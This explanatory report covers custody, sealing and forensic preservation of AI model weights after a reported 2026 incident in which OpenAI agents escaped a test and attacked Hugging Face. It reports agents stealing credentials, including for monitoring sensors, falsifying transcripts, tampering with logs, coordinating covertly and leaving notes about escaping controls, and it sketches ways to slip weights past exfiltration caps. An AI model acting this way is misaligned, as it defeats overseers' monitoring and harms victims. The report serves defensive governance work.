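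RAND recommends backing up weights regularly to protect against loss, but each backup is another copy to seal, and an automatic schedule may make new ones after the quarantine starts. The custodian has to stop scheduled backups of the sealed model and include old backups in the search. RAND also recommends keeping weights on secure servers and off local devices, which leaves the custodian fewer places to search.

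Ideally, the storage system would create an inventory entry automatically whenever it saved a checkpoint. An inventory that people compile after an incident depends on their memory, and some of them may have reasons to leave copies out.

### Hashing the weights

A custodian with an inventory can use hashes to confirm that each sealed copy matches its entry. Hashing is fast enough to be practical. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes, so hashing it at 10 gigabytes a second takes 200 seconds. A hundred checkpoints of that size would take about five and a half hours.

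Hashing at that rate usually requires several processors. The normal method is to cut the file into pieces, hash each piece, and then hash the list of results. The final hash still changes if anyone alters a single number in the weights. The custodian can also compare the old and new lists to see which piece changed.

When moving weights into sealed storage, the custodian should hash the original, copy it, hash the copy, and delete the original only if the hashes match. If the transfer was faulty, deleting the original before this check could destroy the only good copy of the evidence. The custodian should also sign the hash, as the Coalition recommends for checkpoints, because someone who can alter the weights may also be able to alter an unsigned entry in the inventory.

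The developer can also look for unlisted copies by hashing every file it stores and checking for matches. At the same speed, one machine would need about 116 days to hash 100 petabytes (50,000 times the size of the example model), but a hundred machines could finish in just over a day. Hashing only files of a suitable size would be faster.

Searching for matching hashes misses any copy that someone has changed, even harmlessly. The Coalition for Secure AI names three common file formats for weights, and converting a model from one to another gives it a new hash. So does splitting it into a different number of files or storing each parameter in 1 byte instead of 2. The converted model behaves the same or nearly the same. Encrypting a file also changes its hash, so even an honest employee's encrypted backup would not match. Although a match is very strong evidence that a file is a copy, a search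 that finds no matches is therefore weak evidence that no copies exist.

### New keys

Encryption reduces the problem of guarding 2 terabytes of weights to guarding a key, typically 32 bytes long. Someone who has a well-encrypted file but not its key can't run the model. RAND recommends encrypting weights in storage and while they move between machines. In August, OpenAI said it was strengthening the encryption of its more capable models, such as Astra.

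Encryption under a research model's original key is a poor seal. Researchers and automated jobs needed to load the weights, so many people and programs may have had access to the key or to a service that used it. To shut them out, the custodian rekeys the weights, decrypting them with the old key and encrypting them again with a new one that far fewer people can use.

OpenAI had a further reason to do this in July, because on July 19 agents had read 956 secrets from a cloud service where it stored credentials. The ones OpenAI described belonged to its software and monitoring tools, and it did not report that any of them gave access to model weights. Even so, after a leak of that size it would be unwise to keep relying on the old keys.

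Many systems use two layers of keys, in which one key encrypts the file and a second key encrypts the first. Rekeying by replacing only the second key takes moments because the file stays unchanged, but anyone who has already obtained the first key can still read the weights. For a quarantine, the custodian should encrypt the whole file again with a new key, which is not much slower than hashing it.

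The new key also doesn't protect copies made earlier, because anyone who kept an encrypted copy and the old key can still decrypt it. So rekeying is only useful along with removing the old copies, as OpenAI did with those it called "available", and destroying the old key.

### Splitting a key among several holders

If one person holds the new key, that person can open the model alone, lock everyone out by losing the key, or refuse to let investigators in. A custodian can avoid this by splitting the key into shares. The standard method, published by the cryptographer Adi Shamir in 1979, lets the custodian choose how many shares to create and how many are needed to open the model.

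A key can be split among five holders so that any three of them can recover it together. If the key is the number 7, a program picks two random numbers, say 3 and 2, and uses all three numbers to make the curve 7 + 3x + 2x². It gives the five holders the curve's values at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. The key is the value at x = 0, which nobody receives.

Any three values are enough to work out the curve. The first three holders' values rise by 9 (from 12 to 21) and then by 13 (from 21 to 34). On a curve of this kind, the rise grows by the same amount each time, here 4, so the rise before the first value was 5 and the key is 12 − 5 = 7. Two holders with 12 and 21 know only one rise, and for every possible key, some curve fits both their values. Real systems use the same method with very large numbers and slightly different arithmetic, which ensures that two shares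 reveal nothing about the key.

When any three of five holders can open the model, two holders cannot open it on their own or stop the other three from doing so. Requiring four of five would make improper access harder, but two holders could then block an investigation, and losing two shares would make the weights permanently unreadable. Three of five seems a reasonable compromise because a custodian must protect evidence from both misuse and loss.

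Splitting a key only helps if the holders are independent. Five employees who report to the same executive are not much safer than one. The holders could instead include people from the security, legal and safety teams, a board member and someone outside the company. This is a proposal, and no AI law requires it. OpenAI did not report who holds the new keys or whether it split them. It did say it would clarify who has the right to isolate systems and approve their restoration, and a split key would be one way to enforce such rules technically.

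Splitting the key also protects it only while the shares are apart. When three holders combine their shares, the whole key exists on some machine, and whoever controls that machine could keep a copy. The custodian can respond by encrypting the weights with a new key after every opening. In some systems, each holder performs part of the decryption separately, so nobody ever assembles the key. These systems are more complicated, and the decrypted weights are still readable at the end.

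### Logs that reveal tampering

A custodian needs a record of every time someone opens, reads or moves the weights. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends "tamper-evident" logs for checkpoint storage because many insiders can reach it. In a typical design, each entry includes a hash of the entry before it. If somebody edits entry 20, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 21, and anyone who checks the log can detect the edit.

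An administrator with full control of the log could edit entry 20 and recalculate everything after it. The usual defence is to send the latest hash to an outsider at regular intervals. The administrator can't change the outsider's copy, so a rewritten log would not match it. The log should also be on a system that the monitored models can't reach. In July, agents read secrets that included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool.

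Logs from before the incident are useful too, because copying a file requires reading it. Suppose the log shows 40 full reads of a checkpoint, and the inventory matches 38 of them to known servers and backups. The other two reads are the ones to investigate next. This is probably the best way to find a copy that has changed format, since it doesn't depend on what the copy looks like now. It misses copies made before logging began, and further copies made on machines the log doesn't cover.

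Chained hashes protect a log entry only after it is written, so they preserve false entries as well as true ones. This was a practical problem in July. As part of an outside review of the agents' behaviour, Redwood Research found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. The custodian should therefore take its records directly from the storage and key systems, never from a model's account of what it did.

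### Proving deletion

To seal a model, the custodian usually keeps one or two copies and deletes the rest. The custodian can easily confirm that a file no longer appears where it used to be, but the data may still be on the disk, because ordinary deletion often just marks the space as free and leaves the data there until something overwrites it.

Overwriting or physically destroying the disk is more reliable, and a witness can record the serial number. If someone wants to keep the disk, an outside verifier can check deletion by sending the device enough random data to fill its entire storage and then asking for all of it back. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that returns everything has no room left for the weights. At 10 gigabytes a second, filling 20 terabytes of storage takes about 33 minutes, and reading it back takes the same time again.

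The test works only if the verifier knows the device's real capacity, because the weights could survive in hidden storage. The device must also be cut off from other machines during the test, or it could send the weights elsewhere and fetch them back afterwards. A successful test proves only that this device no longer has the weights.

If every copy of a checkpoint is encrypted with the same key, destroying that key makes them all unreadable at once, including backups that nobody has found. With the three-of-five split, only three holders need to destroy their shares. This is a good reason to give each checkpoint its own key from the day it is saved. During a quarantine, the custodian would first use a new key to encrypt the copy it wants to keep, then destroy the old key.

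Nobody can prove that an encryption key is gone. Someone may have written it down, and a holder who promises to destroy a share of it may keep it. Destroying the key also does not seal a copy of the system that somebody saved in decrypted form.

### Copies that no search can rule out

None of these methods proves that no unknown copy exists. A thorough search can reduce the chance that one remains, especially if the logs account for every past reading of the file. But somebody who took the weights before logging began, or through an unlogged route, might have left no trace anywhere a custodian can check.

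Outsiders could at least check whether the known copies are where the developer says they are, but no published review seems to have done this for OpenAI. The company asked the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its understanding of what the models had done on OpenAI's own network and at Hugging Face. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the joint review by Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, covered the agents' behaviour from July 7 to 13, a period that OpenAI chose. That period ended before the lock-down began. The public evidence for the quarantine is therefore OpenAI's own account. It is more credible because it is fairly detailed and includes an embarrassing late discovery, but it still comes from the company with the most to lose.

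Studying the model may give someone another chance to copy it. Researchers normally have to decrypt the weights to run it, and whoever controls the machine at that moment may be able to copy them. The sealed file's hash wouldn't reveal this, because reading a file doesn't change its hash. The key log wouldn't help much either, since it would show an authorised opening whether or not anyone made a copy.

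A custodian can make such copying slower and easier to notice. The weight enclaves that Thiergart and colleagues propose would cap how fast data can leave the facility. With a cap of, say, one megabyte a second, sending out 2 terabytes would take about 23 days, long enough for someone to notice. But a thief could cut that to less than six days by storing each parameter in half a byte, which would reduce the file to 500 gigabytes with some loss of quality.

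## Rules for holding nuclear material and pathogens

For decades, governments have used nuclear safeguards to account for uranium and plutonium, and the US select agent rules do something similar for germs such as anthrax and toxins such as ricin. Neither regime covers model weights, but both are binding law and specific enough to check whether each rule would work for weights. The pathogen rules are the closer match because they deal with organisms that multiply, much as weights can be copied, while the nuclear rules depend on material that cannot be in two places at once.

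### Balancing the nuclear books

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to making them. Its agreements with these states follow the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), better known as INFCIRC/153. The checks aim to detect diversion in time and to deter it through the risk of early detection.

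States track nuclear material mainly by bookkeeping. Each state divides its nuclear activities into "material balance areas", where operators can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays. Suppose a store held 500 kilograms at the last stocktaking, then received 40 and shipped 30, so the books show 510. If the next stocktaking finds 509.2, the missing 0.8 kilograms is "material unaccounted for", and the IAEA reports that figure with its margin of error. A difference within the margin may be only measurement noise, but a larger one needs an explanation.

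Checking nuclear material against the records can reveal a theft that nobody saw, because whatever was stolen is missing from the store. This doesn't work for model weights, which can be copied without removing the original. If a developer's records show three copies of a checkpoint and an audit finds three, a thief may still have a fourth.

Some duties also depend on quantity, measured in "effective kilograms", so small amounts get lighter treatment. Plutonium counts at its full weight, but for uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, the weight is multiplied by the square of the enrichment. Ten kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 percent count as 0.4 effective kilograms, and at 90 percent they count as 8.1. A state must give notice before exporting more than one effective kilogram. A similar threshold would not make sense for copies of a model, because a single copy is enough to run the model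 or make more copies.

Safeguards on nuclear material end when it has been consumed, has been diluted beyond use or has become practically irrecoverable. Running an AI model does not consume it, so its custodian can't wait for it to be used up.

Nuclear accounting covers only material. Nuclear know-how can be copied, as model weights can, and suppliers control it by screening recipients, which is a better precedent for weights than the accounting is. The international suppliers' guidelines, in an edition carried by EDAM (2012), a Turkish think tank, cover technology for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel as well as equipment. Suppliers should authorise these transfers only if the recipient has the required safeguards agreements in force or is applying suitable alternatives in the meantime.

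### Seals and cameras

Inspectors cannot measure everything all the time. The IAEA regularly sends about 275 inspectors into the field, and more than 1,300 facilities and other locations are under its safeguards. Once inspectors have measured something, they can put a seal on the container or leave a camera running. In 2021 they verified about 27,900 seals.

Sandia National Laboratories' overview *Containment and Surveillance* (2013) explains that accountancy shows the material is present, while seals and cameras ensure nothing changes between inspections. INFCIRC/153 calls the result "continuity of knowledge". If a seal is intact, inspectors don't have to measure the contents again.

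A seal works only if opening the container leaves a mark and the contents can't get out any other way. Weights on a networked server meet neither condition. Somebody in another city could copy the file while a camera in the server room recorded nothing. A custodian could instead keep its evidence copies on disconnected drives in sealed boxes, which meet both conditions and are fairly cheap.

A broken seal is a worse problem for model weights than for uranium. Nuclear inspectors can measure the uranium again, and if it is all there, nobody has taken any. But someone could have copied the weights even if their hash still matches, so continuity of knowledge can't be restored once it is lost. Two independent seals, or a seal and a camera, would therefore be sensible.

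INFCIRC/153 also requires a state to send a special report without delay if it believes it may have lost more than a set amount of material, or if a container or barrier has unexpectedly changed so that someone could have removed material. The second trigger is much better for model weights, because copying a file leaves the original in place. A custodian should have to report that someone could have copied the model, even without evidence that anyone did.

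### The moment responsibility passes

Under INFCIRC/153, a state that exports nuclear material remains responsible for it until the receiving state takes over, which must happen no later than the material's arrival. This prevents each state from claiming that the other was responsible. The two states choose the exact point of transfer, and the exporter tells the IAEA in advance where that point is and roughly when the transfer will happen. A state does not become responsible merely because the shipment crosses its territory.

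This rule can apply to weights too because it depends mainly on an agreement. The receiver's responsibility could begin, for example, when it confirms the delivered copy's hash. But the sender of a file still has its own copy, so the agreement must also state that the sender's duty to guard its copies ends once it has deleted them. Until then, both parties should remain responsible for guarding what they hold. Which other legal duties a developer can pass on depends on the law and the contract.

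Exporters normally notify the IAEA at least two weeks before they prepare nuclear material for shipping. The agency may then identify, measure and seal the material, but it may not delay the transfer. A ban on delay is a poor rule for a model under quarantine. When a state returns uranium, the exporter knows that the state no longer has it, but a recipient that returns a drive may have kept a copy of the model. The check on the recipient therefore has to come before the transfer.

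### Registered holders of pathogens

The American pathogen rules require prior approval. They are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins* (2005), which the government has amended many times. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs the scheme with APHIS, an inspection service in the Department of Agriculture.

With some exceptions, nobody may possess, use or transfer a listed agent without a certificate of registration. The certificate lasts at most three years and covers specific agents and activities at one location, which may be a room, a building or a group of buildings. Each holder appoints a Responsible Official, who must be physically present at the site. The government must approve this person and everyone else with access, after a security assessment by the Attorney General. Anyone who could get hold of the agent counts as having access, even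 if they never touch it.

Regulators use registration to track where dangerous material is and who is responsible for it. This works only if there are few enough holders to identify, which is probably true of the most capable unpublished models, since they need large data centres, but not of published weights. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the release of weights as irreversible because they remain permanently accessible. The definition of access could also carry over to AI models, but it would be demanding because it would cover administrators who could give themselves permission to read the weights, as well as the researchers who use them.

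The rules also cover genetically modified versions of the listed agents. The government can exclude a weakened strain that no longer poses a severe threat, but the exclusion ends if anyone restores its virulence. A quarantine order for an AI model could likewise cover every derivative until the holder showed that a particular one was safe, and cover that one again if it were trained further.

This relies on a test that can tell whether the danger is gone, and such tests are less reliable for AI models. A model should not qualify for exclusion merely because it refuses dangerous requests. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that someone who obtains the weights could remove the safeguards. An exclusion should therefore require evidence that the model lacks the dangerous capability.

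If the government suspends or revokes a registration, the holder must immediately stop using the biological agent, secure it against theft, loss or release, and follow the government's instructions for disposing of it. Nothing in this rule depends on biology, so it could apply to model weights almost word for word. It would also have given Anthropic clearer duties than the June directive did.

### Approval and receipt

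A select agent may normally go only to someone already registered to hold it, and CDC or APHIS must authorise the transfer beforehand. The authorisation becomes void at once if the facts behind it change, for instance if the recipient's registration changes. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *APHIS CDC Form 2 Guidance Document*, the sender puts one signed copy of its part of the transfer form in the shipment and sends another to the regulator. The main time limits are:

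| Event | What must happen | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator authorises a transfer | The sender makes the transfer | 30 days |
| The agent arrives | The recipient submits the completed form | 2 business days |
| The agent does not arrive | The recipient alerts the regulator | Immediately, once delivery is 48 hours late |
| A diagnostic laboratory identifies an agent | The laboratory transfers or destroys it | 7 days, or 30 for two kinds of toxin |
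| A laboratory receives an agent as a test of its skills | The laboratory transfers or destroys it | 90 days |

Prior approval stops a careless or dishonest sender from choosing an unsafe recipient. It relies on each transfer being a separate event that the sender can delay until someone has checked the recipient. A deliberate handover of model weights fits this well, but theft does not, whether of weights or of a vial of pathogen.

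Confirmation of receipt detects shipments that disappear on the way, because a stolen package doesn't arrive. If someone copies weights as they cross a network, the recipient still gets a complete file on time and truthfully confirms it. The rule works better for weights on an encrypted drive, because the recipient will notice if the courier loses the drive. Even then, confirmation doesn't show whether anyone else has a copy.

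The rule on transfers also has an exception for transfers within an organisation when the same certificate covers both sender and recipient, according to FindLaw's text of the regulation. For these, the laboratory needs only its own protocol, with chain-of-custody documents and a record of who sent what to whom. The same exception for AI could exempt most transfers of weights, because models move between training, testing and deployment teams all the time. Narrow certificates would fix this. If each one covered a single data centre, a company would need approval to move a sealed model to another.

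### The diagnostic laboratory's deadline

A hospital laboratory that unexpectedly finds anthrax in a patient's sample does not have to register to hold it. The laboratory must secure the agent, report it and, within seven days of identifying it, destroy it on site or transfer it under the usual rules. The limit is 30 days for botulinum neurotoxin and some staphylococcal toxins. Police who seize an agent have a similar exemption, but must pass it to an eligible holder or destroy it "as soon as practicable".

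The deadline stops an unprepared holder from keeping the material indefinitely. The rule depends on the laboratory being able to destroy the material or find a qualified recipient. A file-hosting company could also become an accidental holder of model weights if it found a stolen model in a customer's account. It could transfer the weights to an approved custodian, but it would struggle to prove that it had deleted every backup.

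Seven days is also a long time for weights that people can copy in minutes, and destroying them might remove evidence of the theft. An AI version should require the holder to seal and report the weights at once and transfer them within days. It should allow destruction only with permission. The existing rule already gives the government some flexibility, because the seven-day limit applies unless the Secretary of Health and Human Services directs otherwise.

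### Counting things that multiply

The select agent rules treat toxins and living agents differently. Toxins don't reproduce, so holders track them by quantity. Under the Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Inventory of Select Agents and Toxins*, they must record how much is left in each vial after every use. For living agents in long-term storage, they generally track containers instead. Working stock, which is part of an ongoing experiment, needs no such inventory, but it must stay in a registered place and only approved people may handle it.

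Even counting containers is of limited use, because a thief could take a drop from a vial of bacteria, put the vial back and grow more elsewhere. According to Science Codex's *Securing biological select agents and toxins*, the National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) concluded that relying too much on counting vials creates a false sense of security, because the agents can replicate. It recommended controlling access to the stocks and recording which agents are present, where they are and who has access to them. The same reasoning applies to model weights, which can also be copied.

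Counts are still useful for finding forgotten items. The US Army's infectious disease institute once discovered 9,220 unlogged samples, some decades old, according to The Scientist's *Biosecurity rules under review*. In 2014, a scientist at the National Institutes of Health found old vials of smallpox. The late checkpoint that OpenAI shut down on July 29 is much like these samples and vials.

The rules require a complete audit of the affected stocks in storage when a collection moves, when the scientist in charge arrives or leaves, or after a theft or loss. A developer could run a similar audit when it moves to a new cluster or a lead researcher resigns. Such rules also need good enforcement, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, concluded that the programme "does not meet our key elements of effective oversight", as The Scientist reported. The programme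 oversaw 276 high-containment laboratories at the time.

### Counting keys or computers

If nobody can count copies of an AI system, a regulator might count something else, but encryption keys have the same problem. A key is also a file, and it is even easier to copy because it is far smaller. Splitting a key among several holders doesn't make it any easier to count.

Computers are easier to count than nuclear material. Suppose a model's weights are always encrypted outside a set of approved machines, and each machine has a built-in key that nobody can extract. An inspector could then compare the expected number of machines with the number present, as in a nuclear store. If there were 400 machines at the last audit, 50 arrived and 20 were destroyed in front of a witness, there should be 430. A count of 429 would mean that one is missing, because counting machines involves no measurement error.

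Several publications propose parts of such a system. *AI Security Priorities* supports custody enforced by hardware and suggests that states could use it to verify each other's commitments about who can access or deploy a model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes chips that would securely store certificates about their work, or a count of those certificates. Each chip would send its certificates out periodically and lose some functions if no confirmation came back in time. This resembles the 48-hour rule for late pathogens, with the advantage that a missing chip would also become less useful.

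An inventory can account for every machine even if somebody has stolen the weights. A copy made before the accounting system existed would run on any suitable computer. Someone could also smuggle a readable copy out of an approved machine. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that the real model could be hidden in harmless-looking data, so software checks can't rely on the trained weights a cluster openly exports being the real model. *AI Security Priorities* accepts that hardware custody alone is not a complete solution.

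A count of machines could therefore replace some of the bookkeeping used for nuclear material, but only for a model that has been inside such a system since training. Introducing the system after an incident would be too late for a model that had already been on ordinary servers.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes keeping weights in a small number of places, perhaps the data centre that trained the model and a few others. Another party would need to be able to verify that security there could stop insiders. This arrangement would make seals and inspections much more useful, but security against the most capable states could take many years to build.

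### Objections to borrowing the rules

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls the IAEA the most frequently cited model for international AI governance but doubts that its main strength transfers to AI. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of material, but AI capabilities have no physical equivalent. Nuclear inspectors also don't need to be as capable as the people running a plant, while an inspector may need to be as capable as an AI system to verify what it can do.

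This is a serious objection to a treaty that limits what models can do. It is weaker against custody rules, because an inspector can check a hash or a seal without understanding the model. But the objection is stronger when someone asks to exclude a derivative from quarantine or restart the model, since both decisions depend on what the model can do.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access to models may undermine the safety it is meant to protect. That would count against registering the holders of every model, but much less against sealing one model after an incident.

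EU law currently requires less for AI models than the older rules require for nuclear material or pathogens. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. This duty doesn't require anyone to approve a recipient before a transfer.

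*Beyond the Binary* (2026) comes closer to the select agent rules. It proposes that developers give only trusted users access to some models and require those users to meet security standards, as biomedical data collections such as UK Biobank do. These collections are in one way a better precedent than pathogen collections, because their contents, like model weights, are files. Such rules are weaker at controlling what approved recipients do next. The paper notes that Meta's licence terms prohibited military use of its open models, yet people allegedly used them for that anyway. A regulator can check recipients before the first transfer, but if one of them secretly passes the weights on, nobody checks the next holder. For that reason, *Beyond the Binary* also suggests controlled environments in which researchers can work with a model without receiving its weights.

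## Preserving evidence while shutting a system down

Custody rules protect only the evidence that still exists when a custodian takes over. In the first hours after an AI incident, responders want to wipe the affected machines and revoke every credential the agents might hold, but investigators need those machines unchanged to find out what the agents did. OpenAI's responders faced this conflict in July 2026, and the public record of what they kept is uneven.

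### What the clean-up put at risk

If an agent has had full control of a machine, nobody can trust anything on it, because the agent could have hidden a program anywhere. Responders therefore often "reimage" the machine, replacing everything on its disk with a clean standard installation. This removes hidden programs without anyone having to find them, but it also destroys the files the agent left, the machine's logs and whatever was in memory.

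Revoking a credential damages less evidence because it doesn't alter the disk. But deleting an account may erase the record of its permissions, so disabling it is safer.

OpenAI took these steps after the alert of July 19:

| Step | Purpose | Evidence at risk | Did OpenAI report copying it first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reimaged the machines it knew the agents had compromised | Remove hidden programs | Disks, local logs, memory | No |
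| Ended six groups of programs that models had created | Stop the agents' software | The state of the running programs | No |
| Disabled 311 repositories | Cut off messages between agents | Little, if the contents stayed in place | No |
| Began rebuilding the cluster, its database and its storage | Restore a system people can trust | Settings, database records, stored files | No |
| Removed files from an account on an outside storage service | Take them out of public view | The files themselves | Yes |

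Evidence may still exist despite the four "No" entries. OpenAI later published a timeline that dates many of the agents' actions to the minute, so detailed records survived somewhere, probably in central logs. But central logs contain only what somebody set them up to record, and a half-finished script on a disk may exist nowhere else. OpenAI could show what evidence it kept, without revealing the contents, by publishing a list of what its responders copied, with times and hashes.

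According to the timeline, programs and storage volumes that agents had created were deleted at 17:11 UTC on July 19. That was 26 minutes before the first listed action by OpenAI's responders, and the entry doesn't identify who deleted them. The deletion was containment if the responders did it, but destruction of evidence if the agents did.

OpenAI handled the outside storage account best. Its responders preserved the files before removing them, and on July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials in the files. They contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after its own break-in. Hugging Face had also come across the same storage account in its investigation. Preserving the files also helped with containment, because the two companies might otherwise have taken longer to realise that they were investigating the same incident.

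Preserved evidence is of limited use if nobody studies it. OpenAI saved its package server's storage on July 5 and probably used it to date the agents' first file there to April 20. But in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand that agents had been using the server to communicate.

### Copying before wiping

Forensic practice can serve both needs. ISO/IEC 27037, an international guideline from 2012, covers how to identify, collect, copy and preserve digital evidence. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a related guide, Special Publication 800-86, in 2006. Both recommend copying the evidence, hashing the copy, logging every step and examining only a duplicate. Neither is law, and both predate today's AI models.

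For a machine that an agent has taken over, responders could work in this order:

1. Cut its network connections from outside, but leave it switched on.
2. Copy its memory, which disappears when the power goes.
3. Copy the whole disk with tools from outside the machine, because the agent may have altered the ones on it.
4. Hash both copies and record who made them, when and with what tool.
5. Lock away one set as the master and give investigators a duplicate.
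6. Reimage the machine.

Copying 1 terabyte of memory and 10 terabytes of disk at 1 gigabyte a second takes about three hours, and responders can copy many machines at once. Since they have already isolated the machine in the first step, the main loss from the delay is computing time. The conflict between preserving evidence and shutting the system down is therefore usually about the order of the steps.

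Sometimes responders can't isolate a machine, or the agent is doing damage that only an immediate wipe will stop. It is then reasonable to wipe the machine before preserving evidence, much as crash rules let rescuers move wreckage to reach survivors. Under ISO/IEC 27037, responders should be able to justify such choices, so they should note what they destroyed and why.

A gap in the custody log lets an opponent in court argue that someone altered the evidence during the gap, even though it doesn't prove tampering. Hashes can rebut that argument only for the period after someone first computed them. An agent that controlled a machine for days could have changed the machine's files long before then.

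Running a model doesn't change its weights, which makes them easier to examine than a disk in that respect. Forensic examiners prefer to have spare copies, but a quarantine requires as few as possible. Keeping one master and one working copy, both listed in the inventory, would be a sensible compromise.

A running agent needs different treatment from an ordinary program because much of what it holds in chip memory can be recomputed from the model's weights and the exact text in its context. A complete transcript can therefore replace a copy of the model's memory, but it can't replace a copy of the memory of the machine that ran the agent's tools.

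The transcript has to contain the input the model received at each step, which may differ from the full conversation. Many harnesses shorten long conversations by replacing the earlier parts with a summary. OpenAI found that its models sometimes abused this feature when trying to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs, but it reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors read.

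### Running the agent again

Logs can show what an agent did, but investigators may also want to know why it did it and whether it would do it again. For that they can try to replay the incident by putting the model back in the same situation. They would need:

- the exact checkpoint, stored in the same number format;
- the same version of the harness, including its tools and permissions;
- every instruction and prompt, including the hidden ones that the developer supplied;
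- the responses the agent got from its tools, such as web pages, error messages and notes from other agents;
- the sampling settings, which control how much randomness goes into each choice of words, and the limit on how long the model may reason;
- the software and type of chip that ran the model.

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during the same hacking test, and found that using the harness and system prompt of its commercial products could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. If agents compromised infrastructure in 30 percent of runs under the original conditions, a hundredfold drop would bring the rate to 0.3 percent. An investigator who ran 100 replays with the wrong harness would then have about a 74 percent chance of never seeing it happen.

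A replay on a random sample of tasks would mostly miss the ones that led to trouble. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved were about 22 percent of the test's 898 tasks, but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board.

Even with everything on the list, a replay may differ from the original. A model usually picks each word, or piece of a word, partly at random. Investigators can set the randomness to zero so that the model always takes the likeliest option, but small differences in arithmetic remain because computers round their results, which makes the order of additions matter. A machine that keeps three significant digits and adds 4 to 1,000 gets 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,010. Servers process many requests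 together, and the number of requests can change the order of the additions.

Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They gave a model the same prompt 1,000 times with the randomness set to zero and got 80 different answers. With software that always added numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical. A custodian could use such software to make its replays match one another, but they still might not match the original run, which probably used ordinary software.

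Small differences add up over an agent's long run of actions. If a model repeats its original choice 99.9 percent of the time, a run of 1,000 choices will match the original completely only about 37 percent of the time. The outside world also changes. Hugging Face has closed the weaknesses the agents used, so an investigator would have to simulate the old site, and a simulation can give recorded responses only to requests the agents made at the time.

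Investigators should run many replays, changing one condition at a time, and compare how often the model misbehaves. The results can support a claim that the model tends to misbehave under certain conditions, but investigators need the original logs to establish what a particular agent did during the incident.

### Replaying a recording for new monitors

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) describes a different kind of replay. The company fed the recorded activity from July to its new monitoring system to see whether the system would have raised an alarm. The agents did not act again, so the replay could not diverge from the original run.

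According to Business Today, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. During the real incident, OpenAI's monitors for this kind of misbehaviour were not active in the tests where it began.

Fully testing such a monitoring system on an old incident requires more than a transcript. The first layer looks for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity, so someone must have saved that activity or must run the recorded text through the original weights again. A later layer compares the transcript with network logs. A developer that kept neither the activity nor the weights, or that let the logs expire, could not run the whole test.

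The result is plausible, but it is weak evidence about how the next incident would go. OpenAI ran the test itself, and nobody has published an independent validation. Its engineers also knew what had happened in July, so they may have designed the monitors to catch exactly that. Running the monitors on incidents their designers had never seen would be a better test.

Someone also has to decide whether to stop the activity after an alert. OpenAI received an alert on June 27, two weeks before the break-in, and its on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Under the new procedure, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

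A live case from September is more convincing because it shows how staff actually reacted. A model in training reached the internet, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

### Evidence in the victim's hands

According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced credentials, much as OpenAI did. Hugging Face also had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, brought in outside forensic specialists, and reported the break-in to law enforcement.

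Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible, according to Booth (2026) in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, citing Reuters, adds that the FBI was involved before Hugging Face and OpenAI made contact. Any evidence Hugging Face had secured by then was therefore outside OpenAI's control from the start.

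Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on its own machines. This kept the evidence, including working credentials, with Hugging Face alone. It also avoided a possible conflict of interest, since Hugging Face could not have ruled out at the time that one of those providers had built the model that attacked it.

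Hugging Face later recovered records of about 17,600 of the agent's actions from July 9 to 13, according to the reconstruction quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Most of the detail came from the agent's logs on a code sandbox it had used, which Hugging Face matched with records from its own platform. The sandbox was apparently on someone else's infrastructure, so a quick clean-up there could have destroyed some of the victim's best evidence.

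A victim's records are valuable because the developer can't edit them. That matters more when agents try to tamper with their own message logs, as OpenAI's models sometimes did. If the developer's and victim's logs of an action match, any error or forgery would have to be in both. But a victim may want to play down its weak security, and it sees only part of what happened. Hugging Face could see commands arriving, but not the agents' instructions or reasoning, and it did not know which model was behind them.

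Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to make companies publish agent traces that show what engineers asked for and what the agents did. Publication would let outsiders check a developer's account, but it could also give attackers methods that work and other people's credentials. Companies would achieve most of the same purpose by giving the full traces to the victim and investigators and publishing an edited version.

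### Duties to preserve

In early August, fifteen state attorneys general sent OpenAI a formal notice to preserve every record of the breach, including any notes that an agent had left "for future versions of itself" about escaping OpenAI's controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Alabama's attorney general followed with a subpoena.

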